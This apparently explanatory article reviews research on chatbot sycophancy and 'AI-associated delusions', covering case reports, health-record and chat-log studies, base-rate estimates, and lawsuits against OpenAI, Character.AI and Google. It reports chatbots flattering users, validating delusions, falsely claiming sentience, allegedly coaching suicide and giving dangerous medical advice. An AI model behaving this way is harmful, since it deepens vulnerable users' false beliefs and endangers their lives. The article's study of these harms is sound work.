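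Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In their study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral AI did. This study and the one by Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other, but the newer results raise the possibility that criticism produced part of the earlier effect.

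Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation). They spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no significant change in their intellectual humility or in how they compared themselves with the average person. If weeks of flattery greatly inflated most people's opinion of themselves, a trial of this size should have detected it.

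### The gap between sycophancy and delusions

These findings fall well short of showing that sycophancy produces delusions. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Someone who rates herself 5 instead of 4 out of 7 for being right in an argument with her flatmate has an ordinary opinion. None of these experiments measured delusional beliefs or set out to recruit people at high risk of psychosis, and the longest lasted three weeks. The benchmarks cannot supply the missing evidence because they measure what a chatbot writes. A model that goes along with a delusional statement in *Syco-bench* fails the test, but the test involves no user whose beliefs could change.

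A company could make its chatbot less sycophantic for a random half of its users and have clinicians, unaware of who had which version, assess a sample from each half over several months. If fewer people in the less sycophantic group developed delusions, that would be strong evidence of general causation. This study would be easier to defend than giving vulnerable people a more flattering chatbot to see whether they became ill, which researchers could hardly justify.

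The April update also created a rough natural experiment, because it was live for only a few days. OpenAI could compare how often conversations showed signs of delusion before, during and after those days, but it reports no such comparison in either of its accounts. A rise would still be hard to interpret, because a more agreeable ChatGPT might lead people who were already deluded to write about their beliefs more openly, which would increase the count even if nobody had become ill.

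## "AI psychosis" and the evidence that chatbots cause delusions

In 2023, before the GPT-4o update, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), he reasoned that the conversations feel real while the technology is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia.

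The press reported cases two years later. The earliest press article cited in the clinical case report *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is a *Rolling Stone* piece of 4 May 2025 about people losing relatives to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies". The *New York Times* followed on 13 June, and on 28 June *Futurism* used "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline. In July, Østergaard (2025) wrote a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*. By August, Dolan (2025) had called Østergaard's hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient" in *ChatGPT psychosis?*.

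Psychiatric journals had published almost nothing on AI psychosis by then. Pierre and colleagues knew of one earlier case, in which a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The bromide had poisoned the patient, so the case is little evidence of whether conversation alone can make someone ill.

"AI psychosis" is now the popular label, but neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the DSM and the ICD, includes it. A more cautious term is "AI-associated delusions", which means delusions that begin or worsen during chatbot use, whatever the cause.

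### Psychosis, delusions and the dispute over the label

*Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes psychosis as a set of symptoms involving some loss of contact with reality. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis lists the symptoms as delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. He ranks beliefs by how strongly a person holds them, and counts a belief as a delusion only if the person is completely certain of it. In his terms, a man who is 60 per cent sure that ChatGPT has chosen him as a prophet has an unusual idea, which would become a delusion if he became certain.

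Some researchers object to the term "AI psychosis" because most published accounts describe delusions and rarely mention hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. The objection is reasonable but does not make the cases less serious. According to Girgis, any one of the four kinds of symptom is enough for psychosis, and psychiatrists already diagnose delusional disorder.

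John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all. He says this obscures the cases in which a chatbot may really have made a patient ill.

Defenders of the label "AI psychosis" claim little for it. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses it only as a description, and *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging* (Hudon, 2026) calls it "emerging shorthand". The best argument for the label is that it may help people seek care. A woman who has never heard of delusional disorder might recognise her husband in an article about AI psychosis and call a doctor. NIMH says that patients commonly have symptoms for more than a year before treatment and that early treatment often brings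 a better recovery. Newspapers and helplines therefore have a good reason to use the phrase, but an expert witness has less reason to, because it suggests a cause that the expert is supposed to prove.

### Four roles for a chatbot

Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux wrote a paper that replaces the single label "AI psychosis" with four roles. The last column of the table adds what each role implies about the patient's life without the chatbot.

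| Role | What the chatbot does | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | The person would probably have stayed well, at least for a time |
| Amplifier | Worsens an existing illness | The person would have been ill, but less so |
| Co-author | Develops a story with the user that encourages risky acts | The person might have been ill but not acted on it |
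| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | The delusion would probably have had another subject |

Torous's example of a chatbot as co-author is a 2021 case in which a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen after a chatbot had encouraged his plan. His example of a chatbot as the object of a delusion is a hypothetical person in the early stages of schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. People have long had similar delusions about radio and television. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) argues that chatbot cases are familiar illnesses in a new form, although a chatbot can more easily reinforce a delusion because it answers.

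Torous considers the catalyst role very rare. When the press began to report on AI psychosis, he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. Girgis likewise thinks that chatbots reinforce unusual ideas rather than create them. But the difference between reinforcing and creating is partly a matter of wording. If a chatbot moved the would-be prophet from 60 per cent conviction to certainty, it would have reinforced an idea but also, by Girgis's own definition, caused a delusion.

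A chatbot can also play more than one of these roles at once, because they depend on different facts. Whether it is a catalyst or an amplifier depends on the patient's medical history, whether it is a co-author depends on the conversation, and whether it is an object depends on what the patient believes. A company is still responsible if its product was only an amplifier, since a man who was managing his schizophrenia well and relapsed because of a chatbot has still suffered an injury.

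### A woman who looked for her brother

Pierre and colleagues' case of Ms A shows how hard it is to determine a chatbot's role in a patient's delusions, even with full records. Ms A was 26 and worked in medicine. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and ADHD, but she had never been psychotic. After a long spell on call with very little sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

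ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept prompting it through another sleepless night and told it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed online traces of him and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It also told her "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something." Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

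Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and was hospitalised again, for three days.

ChatGPT was a catalyst if the term requires only that the patient had no history of psychosis, but not if she must have been healthy before, as Augustin and colleagues put it. ChatGPT was also partly the object of her delusions, and it helped write the story about her brother.

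The chat logs are good evidence that ChatGPT shaped her beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made her psychotic, because sleep deprivation and some prescription drugs can cause psychosis by themselves. Augustin and colleagues summarise her later episode as a relapse on returning to the chatbot, but Pierre and colleagues think it may be evidence against ChatGPT as the cause, because the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She was also off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep. To separate these causes, a doctor would need to know what happened when she slept badly without using a chatbot, or used one while well rested.

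Other case reports have the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his mania. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested she had supernatural powers. She came to hospital with a low fever, cold symptoms, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors also had to investigate physical illness.

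### Reports, records and what they leave out

The table ranks the published evidence by how much it can reveal about causes, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users and replayed chats | 677 conversation histories in one test | No person whose beliefs could change |
| Series of press cases | 20 cases | Little medical history |
| Reports to a support group | 185 reports | Only people who suspected harm |
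| Clinical case reports | Usually one patient each | Nobody to compare the patient with |
| Health records | 28 of 215,712 US patients; 38 of nearly 54,000 Danish patients | Staff do not ask everyone about chatbots |
| Chat logs | 19 users and about 391,000 messages | No users who stayed well |

Tests on chatbots are the weakest evidence that chatbots cause delusions, for the same reason that sycophancy benchmarks cannot show harm, but they can show whether the product has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and escalated delusions, while GPT-5 sometimes calmed the conversation and sometimes corrected and reinforced a delusion in the same sentence. *DelusionEval* (2026) used conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with such spirals.

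A group at King's College London compiled the case series from press reports. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, covers about 15 cases, and the group's paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* covers 20. The delusions had three recurring themes: spiritual revelation, a sentient or godlike AI, and romance with the AI. The group concludes that the evidence so far suggests chatbots reinforce delusions, not that they cause new cases of schizophrenia. Even that is a lot to infer from news stories, which may leave out a patient's drug use or family history of psychosis.

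A larger set of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 reports from users and 90 from relatives, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. The beliefs were more often grandiose (58 reports) than persecutory (35), as one might expect if flattery played a part.

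The form's questions may have influenced some of the results. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 47 of the 102 reports, and the version for relatives asked directly whether the person had called the AI conscious or alive. That version did not ask about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and only 9 per cent of these second-hand reports mentioned one, compared with 55 per cent of first-hand reports. A relative's account of a chatbot causing delusions in a healthy person may therefore leave out an earlier illness.

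The raters agreed only moderately on who had delusions, with a kappa of 0.52. They agreed less (0.35) on whether the illness was new, the judgement that separates a catalyst from an amplifier. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update that April and extended ChatGPT's memory across chats. But the number of users was growing, and press coverage rose sharply in May, so people who fell ill that summer may have been more likely to blame a chatbot. Morrin and Pollak, who led the study, have funding from OpenAI for other research.

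Health records are better evidence because clinicians have examined the patients. In the Danish study described in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard's team searched patients' notes for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse, including 11 with delusions. Østergaard thinks there are many more such cases. He accepts that the study does not prove a causal link but argues that doctors already know enough to advise patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. That advice is sensible because patients usually lose little by using a chatbot less, even if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken.

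The American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), is the closest to a cohort study published so far. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

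Seventeen of the 28 patients in the first group were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the other two groups, but the raters classed only three cases as catalysts, in which the chatbot appeared to start the illness, against 18 amplifiers and six objects. Most of the 28 had received psychiatric treatment before, and people often have milder symptoms before a first episode, so the result depends heavily on when the raters considered the illness to have begun. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating scheme.

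Bergson and colleagues' comparison groups cannot show whether chatbots cause psychosis, because every patient in all three groups was psychotic. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but this is not strong evidence against the model, because more than half of the study period came after that date and chatbot use was growing throughout. The study's rate of 0.013 per cent covers diagnosed patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent covers users who show possible signs in one week. The two rates therefore measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues say that theirs "converges" with OpenAI's.

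### What chat logs can show

Health records seldom include the conversations with chatbots. Moore and colleagues obtained the complete logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many of them came through the Human Line Project, so some may also have contributed to the 185 reports. A language model labelled each message. It classified 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It classified 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as containing false claims of sentience and more than 80 per cent as showing signs of sycophancy.

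These figures describe delusional conversations well, but the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. If chatbots are just as sycophantic with people who stay well, the 80 per cent figure cannot explain why these 19 people did not.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of the messages to investigate who was influencing whom. They compared a model in which user and chatbot affect each other with one in which the chatbot merely echoes the user. In the two-way model, the chance that a user's next message is delusional depends on a baseline and two kinds of built-up influence:

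log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ is the influence of the user's own. Each delusional message adds to one of them, and the influence then fades with every turn. For a typical user, α was −2.98, so about 5 per cent of messages would be delusional with no earlier influence. The chatbot's coefficient, β₁, was 1.25. Before it fades, one unit of chatbot influence would raise that 5 per cent to about 15 per cent, but the influence halves in less than one turn. It can still build up if the chatbot keeps producing delusional messages, and the chatbots' delusional messages did tend to lead to more from the chatbots.

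The two-way model fitted the logs much better, but with 390,000 messages even a small influence would be statistically significant. Mehta and colleagues describe their evidence as Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another. They say this is necessary for a causal effect but does not prove one. A user who has not slept for two days may become more delusional during a night and elicit more delusional replies from the chatbot, and the model does not account for the lost sleep.

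The labelling may also have exaggerated the link, because the language model read the three preceding messages as context when it labelled each one. An ambiguous reply such as "yes, I can feel it" may look delusional because the chatbot has just said it is alive. The chatbot could then appear to influence users more than it did, because its words affected how their messages were labelled. Researchers could check this by labelling a sample of user messages with the chatbot's words hidden.

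### The coincidence problem

So many people use chatbots that some will become psychotic while using one, even if chatbots have no effect. NIMH says studies put new cases of psychosis at 15 to 100 per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. At those rates, between 120,000 and 800,000 of them would develop psychosis every year even if ChatGPT played no part.

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, ChatGPT's users would have about 213,000 new cases a year, or 4,100 a week. The estimate is rough because rates varied widely between places and most of the studies were European. Even so, the annual figure is more than a thousand times the 185 reports from the support group.

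These reports may concern only people who were absorbed in a chatbot, rather than users in general. But if one user in 20 is that absorbed, and such users are no more prone to psychosis than anyone else, there would still be more than 10,000 new cases among them every year. Many would talk to the chatbot about their delusions, and some of the logs would look damning.

Case counts therefore can neither show nor rule out that chatbots cause psychosis. If chatbots raised the rate of new psychosis by a tenth, about 21,000 more people would become ill each year among 800 million users. A region with a million users would have about 293 new cases a year instead of 266. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about 16, so local psychiatrists could easily miss the increase. Torous's missing wave is good evidence against an epidemic but is compatible with a harm on this scale.

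The calculation covers only new cases of psychosis, so it excludes people who were already psychotic and got worse, who are probably the larger group, and people with unusual beliefs who never see a doctor.

### Studies that could settle it

A case-control study would be the quickest way to test for general causation. Researchers would ask people in a first episode of psychosis, and similar people without psychosis, how they used chatbots beforehand. Suppose 60 of 200 patients had been heavy users, compared with 40 of 200 controls. The odds of heavy use would be 60 to 140 among the patients and 40 to 160 among the controls, for an odds ratio of 1.7. For a rare illness, that means heavy users have roughly 1.7 times the risk of other people.

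If the whole difference were causal, chatbots would account for about 42 per cent of the cases among heavy users. A plaintiff's expert could use such a result to argue that chatbots can cause psychosis. The result alone would not show that a chatbot more likely than not caused a particular plaintiff's illness, so the plaintiff's lawyer would also need evidence about that person, such as chat logs and a medical history without other risk factors.

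The main difficulty is determining whether heavy chatbot use began before the illness. Social withdrawal and disturbed sleep often come before psychosis, and someone who is alone and awake at night may well turn to a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom. Researchers would have to measure use before the first signs of illness, preferably from dated logs, because patients may not remember when their use increased. With logs, they could also compare each patient's use just before the illness with that patient's use months earlier, which removes the effect of genes and upbringing. López González writes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, hope to learn more from such logs.

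An experiment would give the clearest answer. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to study delusions, but that objection hardly applies to the trial suggested earlier, in which a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic for half of its users. The bigger problem is that new cases of psychosis are so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. With 10,000 people in each half, researchers would expect fewer than three new cases per half in a year. With a million in each half, they would expect about 266 in the ordinary group, and 213 in the less sycophantic group if the change prevented a fifth of cases. That difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The researchers would also need two million people to consent to sharing their health records, and only the largest AI companies have enough users to run such a trial.

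## The injuries alleged in lawsuits over chatbots

People who believe that a chatbot harmed them or their children have sued without waiting for such a trial. By October 2026 OpenAI alone faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and families had also sued Character.AI and Google.

Each plaintiff alleges an injury, such as a death, and a mechanism by which the chatbot caused it, such as dependence, flattery or delusion. Researchers dispute many of the mechanisms, but most of the injuries are plain facts. The table lists injuries and mechanisms separately for seven of the suits, and everything in it is an allegation.

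| Plaintiff | Alleged injury | Alleged mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia, against Character.AI and Google | Her teenage son's suicide | A chatbot that passed itself off as a real person and a lover |
| Parents of Adam Raine, 16, against OpenAI | His suicide | ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan |
| Family of Joshua Enneking, against OpenAI | His suicide | ChatGPT insulted him and alerted nobody |
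| Allan Brooks, against OpenAI | Weeks lost to a false belief, and the price of a subscription | Flattery that sustained the belief |
| A Californian with bipolar disorder, against OpenAI | A suicide attempt | ChatGPT deepened his delusions |
| A North Carolina couple, against Google | Their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot | An obsession with the Gemini chatbot |
| Parents of a woman with epilepsy, against OpenAI | Her death | ChatGPT's plan for reducing her medication |

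### Where the injury is beyond dispute

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14, and she alleges that his mental health then declined severely. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Neither claim requires a jury to find that he was addicted, just as the jury in K.G.M.'s case could find Meta liable without deciding whether she was addicted. Lawyers still use the word, as the law professor Eric Goldman did in titling his commentary *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

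Some suits involve medical conditions whose existence is not in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of the woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. A neurologist can tell a jury what happens when a patient stops taking such a drug. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

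Proving causation can still require proving a contested condition, such as dependence on a chatbot, especially when the plaintiff alleges a long chain of events. Adam Raine's parents can rely on a short chain. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which recounts several of the private suits, quotes messages that ChatGPT allegedly sent Adam a few hours before he died. ChatGPT had also allegedly discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. Jurors can read those messages and decide whether he would probably have lived without them. They may want to hear from an expert on adolescent suicide, but his parents don't have to prove that he was dependent on ChatGPT.

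A plaintiff who alleges that months of use isolated a child and made him ill has to explain how conversation could do that, and the usual explanation is dependence. The company can then raise the objections that researchers have raised against one another, such as borrowed questionnaires and trials that had no group without a chatbot. Garcia alleged a decline over months, but she also described a last exchange, summarised in Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, in which her son asked a character whether she wanted him to come home to her. The character said yes, and he killed himself moments later. A plaintiff has good reason to plead both, because a jury that doesn't accept that months of use caused the harm may still accept that the last exchange did.

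Even a plaintiff with an undisputed injury and no contested condition can lose on causation. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

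### Free speech and the design of the product

Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss Garcia's product liability claim. It argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, or alternatively that the app is a service, not a product. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. According to a report published by Middle Tennessee State University, she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. She dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Futurism notes that such a claim is hard to prove when the person who allegedly suffered the distress has died.

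Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Her distinction gives plaintiffs a reason to blame a chatbot's design instead of particular messages. The messages are often the best evidence of causation, but a company will call them protected speech. Blaming the design avoids that defence, though the harms people usually attribute to design, such as dependence and compulsive use, are the hardest for researchers to measure.

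Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by blaming missing safeguards. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, and then did not. Jurors can understand that failure as a design defect without any theory of dependence, but they would still have to decide whether a report would have saved him.

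Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This seems too broad, since every message a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" and says that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot, unlike a film, composes replies to a particular child. But a higher court could well give more weight to free speech than Conway did.

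Conway also did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true. At that stage a judge asks only whether the facts alleged, if proved, would support a claim. For example, Garcia relied on concerns that Google employees had raised in 2021 about people reading too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Goldman points out that Conway could not consider evidence of what Google later did about those concerns.

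### Prior illness and misuse

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards.

His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have survived if he had not used ChatGPT. They do not rule out causation, because a person already at risk may be the easiest to harm. The 100 referrals help OpenAI against the charge that it designed ChatGPT to encourage suicide, but they do not establish what effect the other messages had.

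The misuse defence is weaker if OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which suggests that such conversations are a predictable part of running ChatGPT. However, it published that estimate in October 2025, six months after Adam died, so his parents would need other evidence of what the company knew before his death.

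A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT drive him deeper into his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, describes what appears to be the same suit. Because the man's prior illness is part of his claim, he is alleging that ChatGPT was what Torous and his colleagues call an amplifier.

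The plaintiff has an advantage over someone who claims to be addicted, because psychiatrists have long recognised bipolar disorder and the delusions it can bring. But manic episodes also occur without chatbots, so his experts will have to estimate how this episode would have gone if he had not used ChatGPT, perhaps by comparing it with earlier ones. The comparison would help him if the earlier episodes were milder and followed similar stress and lost sleep, but it would help OpenAI if they were just as bad.

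The parents in the Gemini case, by contrast, allege that Google carelessly released a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued laptops, and that it led their "once-healthy" daughter into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If she was healthy, Google cannot blame an earlier illness. But calling her healthy gives Google's lawyers a reason to search her medical and school records, and signs of earlier depression would damage this case more than the Californian's.

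"Obsession" is not a diagnosis either, but the parents may not need one if they can show that Gemini coached their daughter's plans, as they allege. Their case is now in federal court in California, where any expert on chatbot dependence would have to meet the Daubert standard. The bipolar case is in California state court, where an expert would have to meet *Sargon*, the standard Kuhl applied to the social media experts. The two judges could therefore reach different decisions about the same research.

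### When a false belief is the injury

Allan Brooks's suit, one of seven filed against OpenAI in November 2025, depends much more on a contested condition. According to Florida, Brooks had never finished high school and was musing about mathematics when ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil". Over the following weeks it told him he had broken modern cryptography, urged him to warn government agencies, and suggested that at least one of them was probably watching him. Brooks eventually learned that ChatGPT had made everything up.

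A defence expert could question whether Brooks was ever deluded. Girgis's definition requires complete certainty, and Brooks may not have met it because he repeatedly asked whether the theory was real. ChatGPT's reply that he was not hallucinating could have harmed him even if he was not deluded. OpenAI could therefore win the argument about the diagnosis without showing that the reply was acceptable.

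Brooks's clearest and smallest loss is the price of a paid ChatGPT subscription. ChatGPT allegedly told him he needed one to work out his theory fully, and he bought it at once. The chat log and a receipt could prove this without a psychiatrist's testimony. But the subscription price would be poor compensation for weeks of fear, and to recover more, Brooks would need evidence about his state of mind.

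Florida uses Brooks's case as evidence that ChatGPT is sycophantic, citing an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. These rates seem extreme for a conversation about a worthless theory, but they come from one man's chats, with no comparison to users who stayed well. Florida also cites the *Washington Post*'s finding that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is much weaker evidence, because many of those users may have been right or may only have wanted help with a task.

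The state also misapplies an admission by OpenAI. It says that Raine, Enneking and Brooks used GPT-4o, and that OpenAI has admitted this model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing the update that it withdrew in late April 2025. Adam Raine had died earlier that month, so the admission cannot describe any answer he received. GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic before the update too, but his parents would have to prove that from his chats or from tests of the earlier version.

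### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

Character Technologies reached a mediated settlement with the family of the teenager who died, according to News Radio 96.7's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family and put pressure on a company, but it leaves the allegations unproved. No jury in Garcia's case will decide how much Character.AI contributed to her son's decline compared with everything else in his life, and other plaintiffs cannot cite a finding that the app was defective.

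Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued the company, alleging that their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people who later win damages may have to share what money remains with other creditors, so families who prove that a chatbot caused an injury may still receive little compensation.

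Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the business or its user data would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's blog post *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which quotes their notice, explains that the notice reserves the states' right to object but does not oppose a sale. The attorneys general asked for attention to child safety and age checks, and a buyer could address both without accepting that anyone had been addicted to the product.

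### The states sue OpenAI

Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its complaint also names chief executive Sam Altman and makes ten claims, including consumer protection violations, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The decision did not address whether Florida's allegations were true. The same month, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

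On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits are based on state consumer protection laws. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, emphasizes what the company told the public about safety.

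OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. California has also sued OpenAI, but the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, not its users' mental health.

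### What a state has to prove

Florida's consumer protection law prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. The table lists the tests the state cites from earlier court decisions, with an example of how each might apply to ChatGPT.

| Claim | What Florida must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to the consumer's detriment | OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe, but it often gives them dangerous advice |
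| Unfairness, older test | A practice that offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious | OpenAI offers children a product it knows to be dangerous, without checking their age |
| Unfairness, newer test | A substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Users follow harmful medical advice because nothing warned them that it might be wrong |

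None of these tests mentions a clinical disorder, so Florida can win on any of them without proving that one exists. The other eight states are suing under their own laws, which may differ in detail, but a claim that a company lied about safety does not normally require a diagnosis.

A deception claim can also draw on tests in which researchers pose as users. These tests reveal little about whether chatbots make people ill, but they are good evidence of whether a product behaves as its maker advertises. Florida cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, who posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. It also cites a study in which chatbots supported, 90 per cent of the time, a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact.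 That study is less useful against OpenAI because it combined ChatGPT's results with those of other chatbots.

Florida most directly attacks OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI could reply that its advertising promised an effort and not a result, since a product can help keep people safe and still fail to protect some of them. A judge or jury can decide whether a reasonable parent would read the advertising that narrowly, and they don't need to settle any question in psychology to do so.

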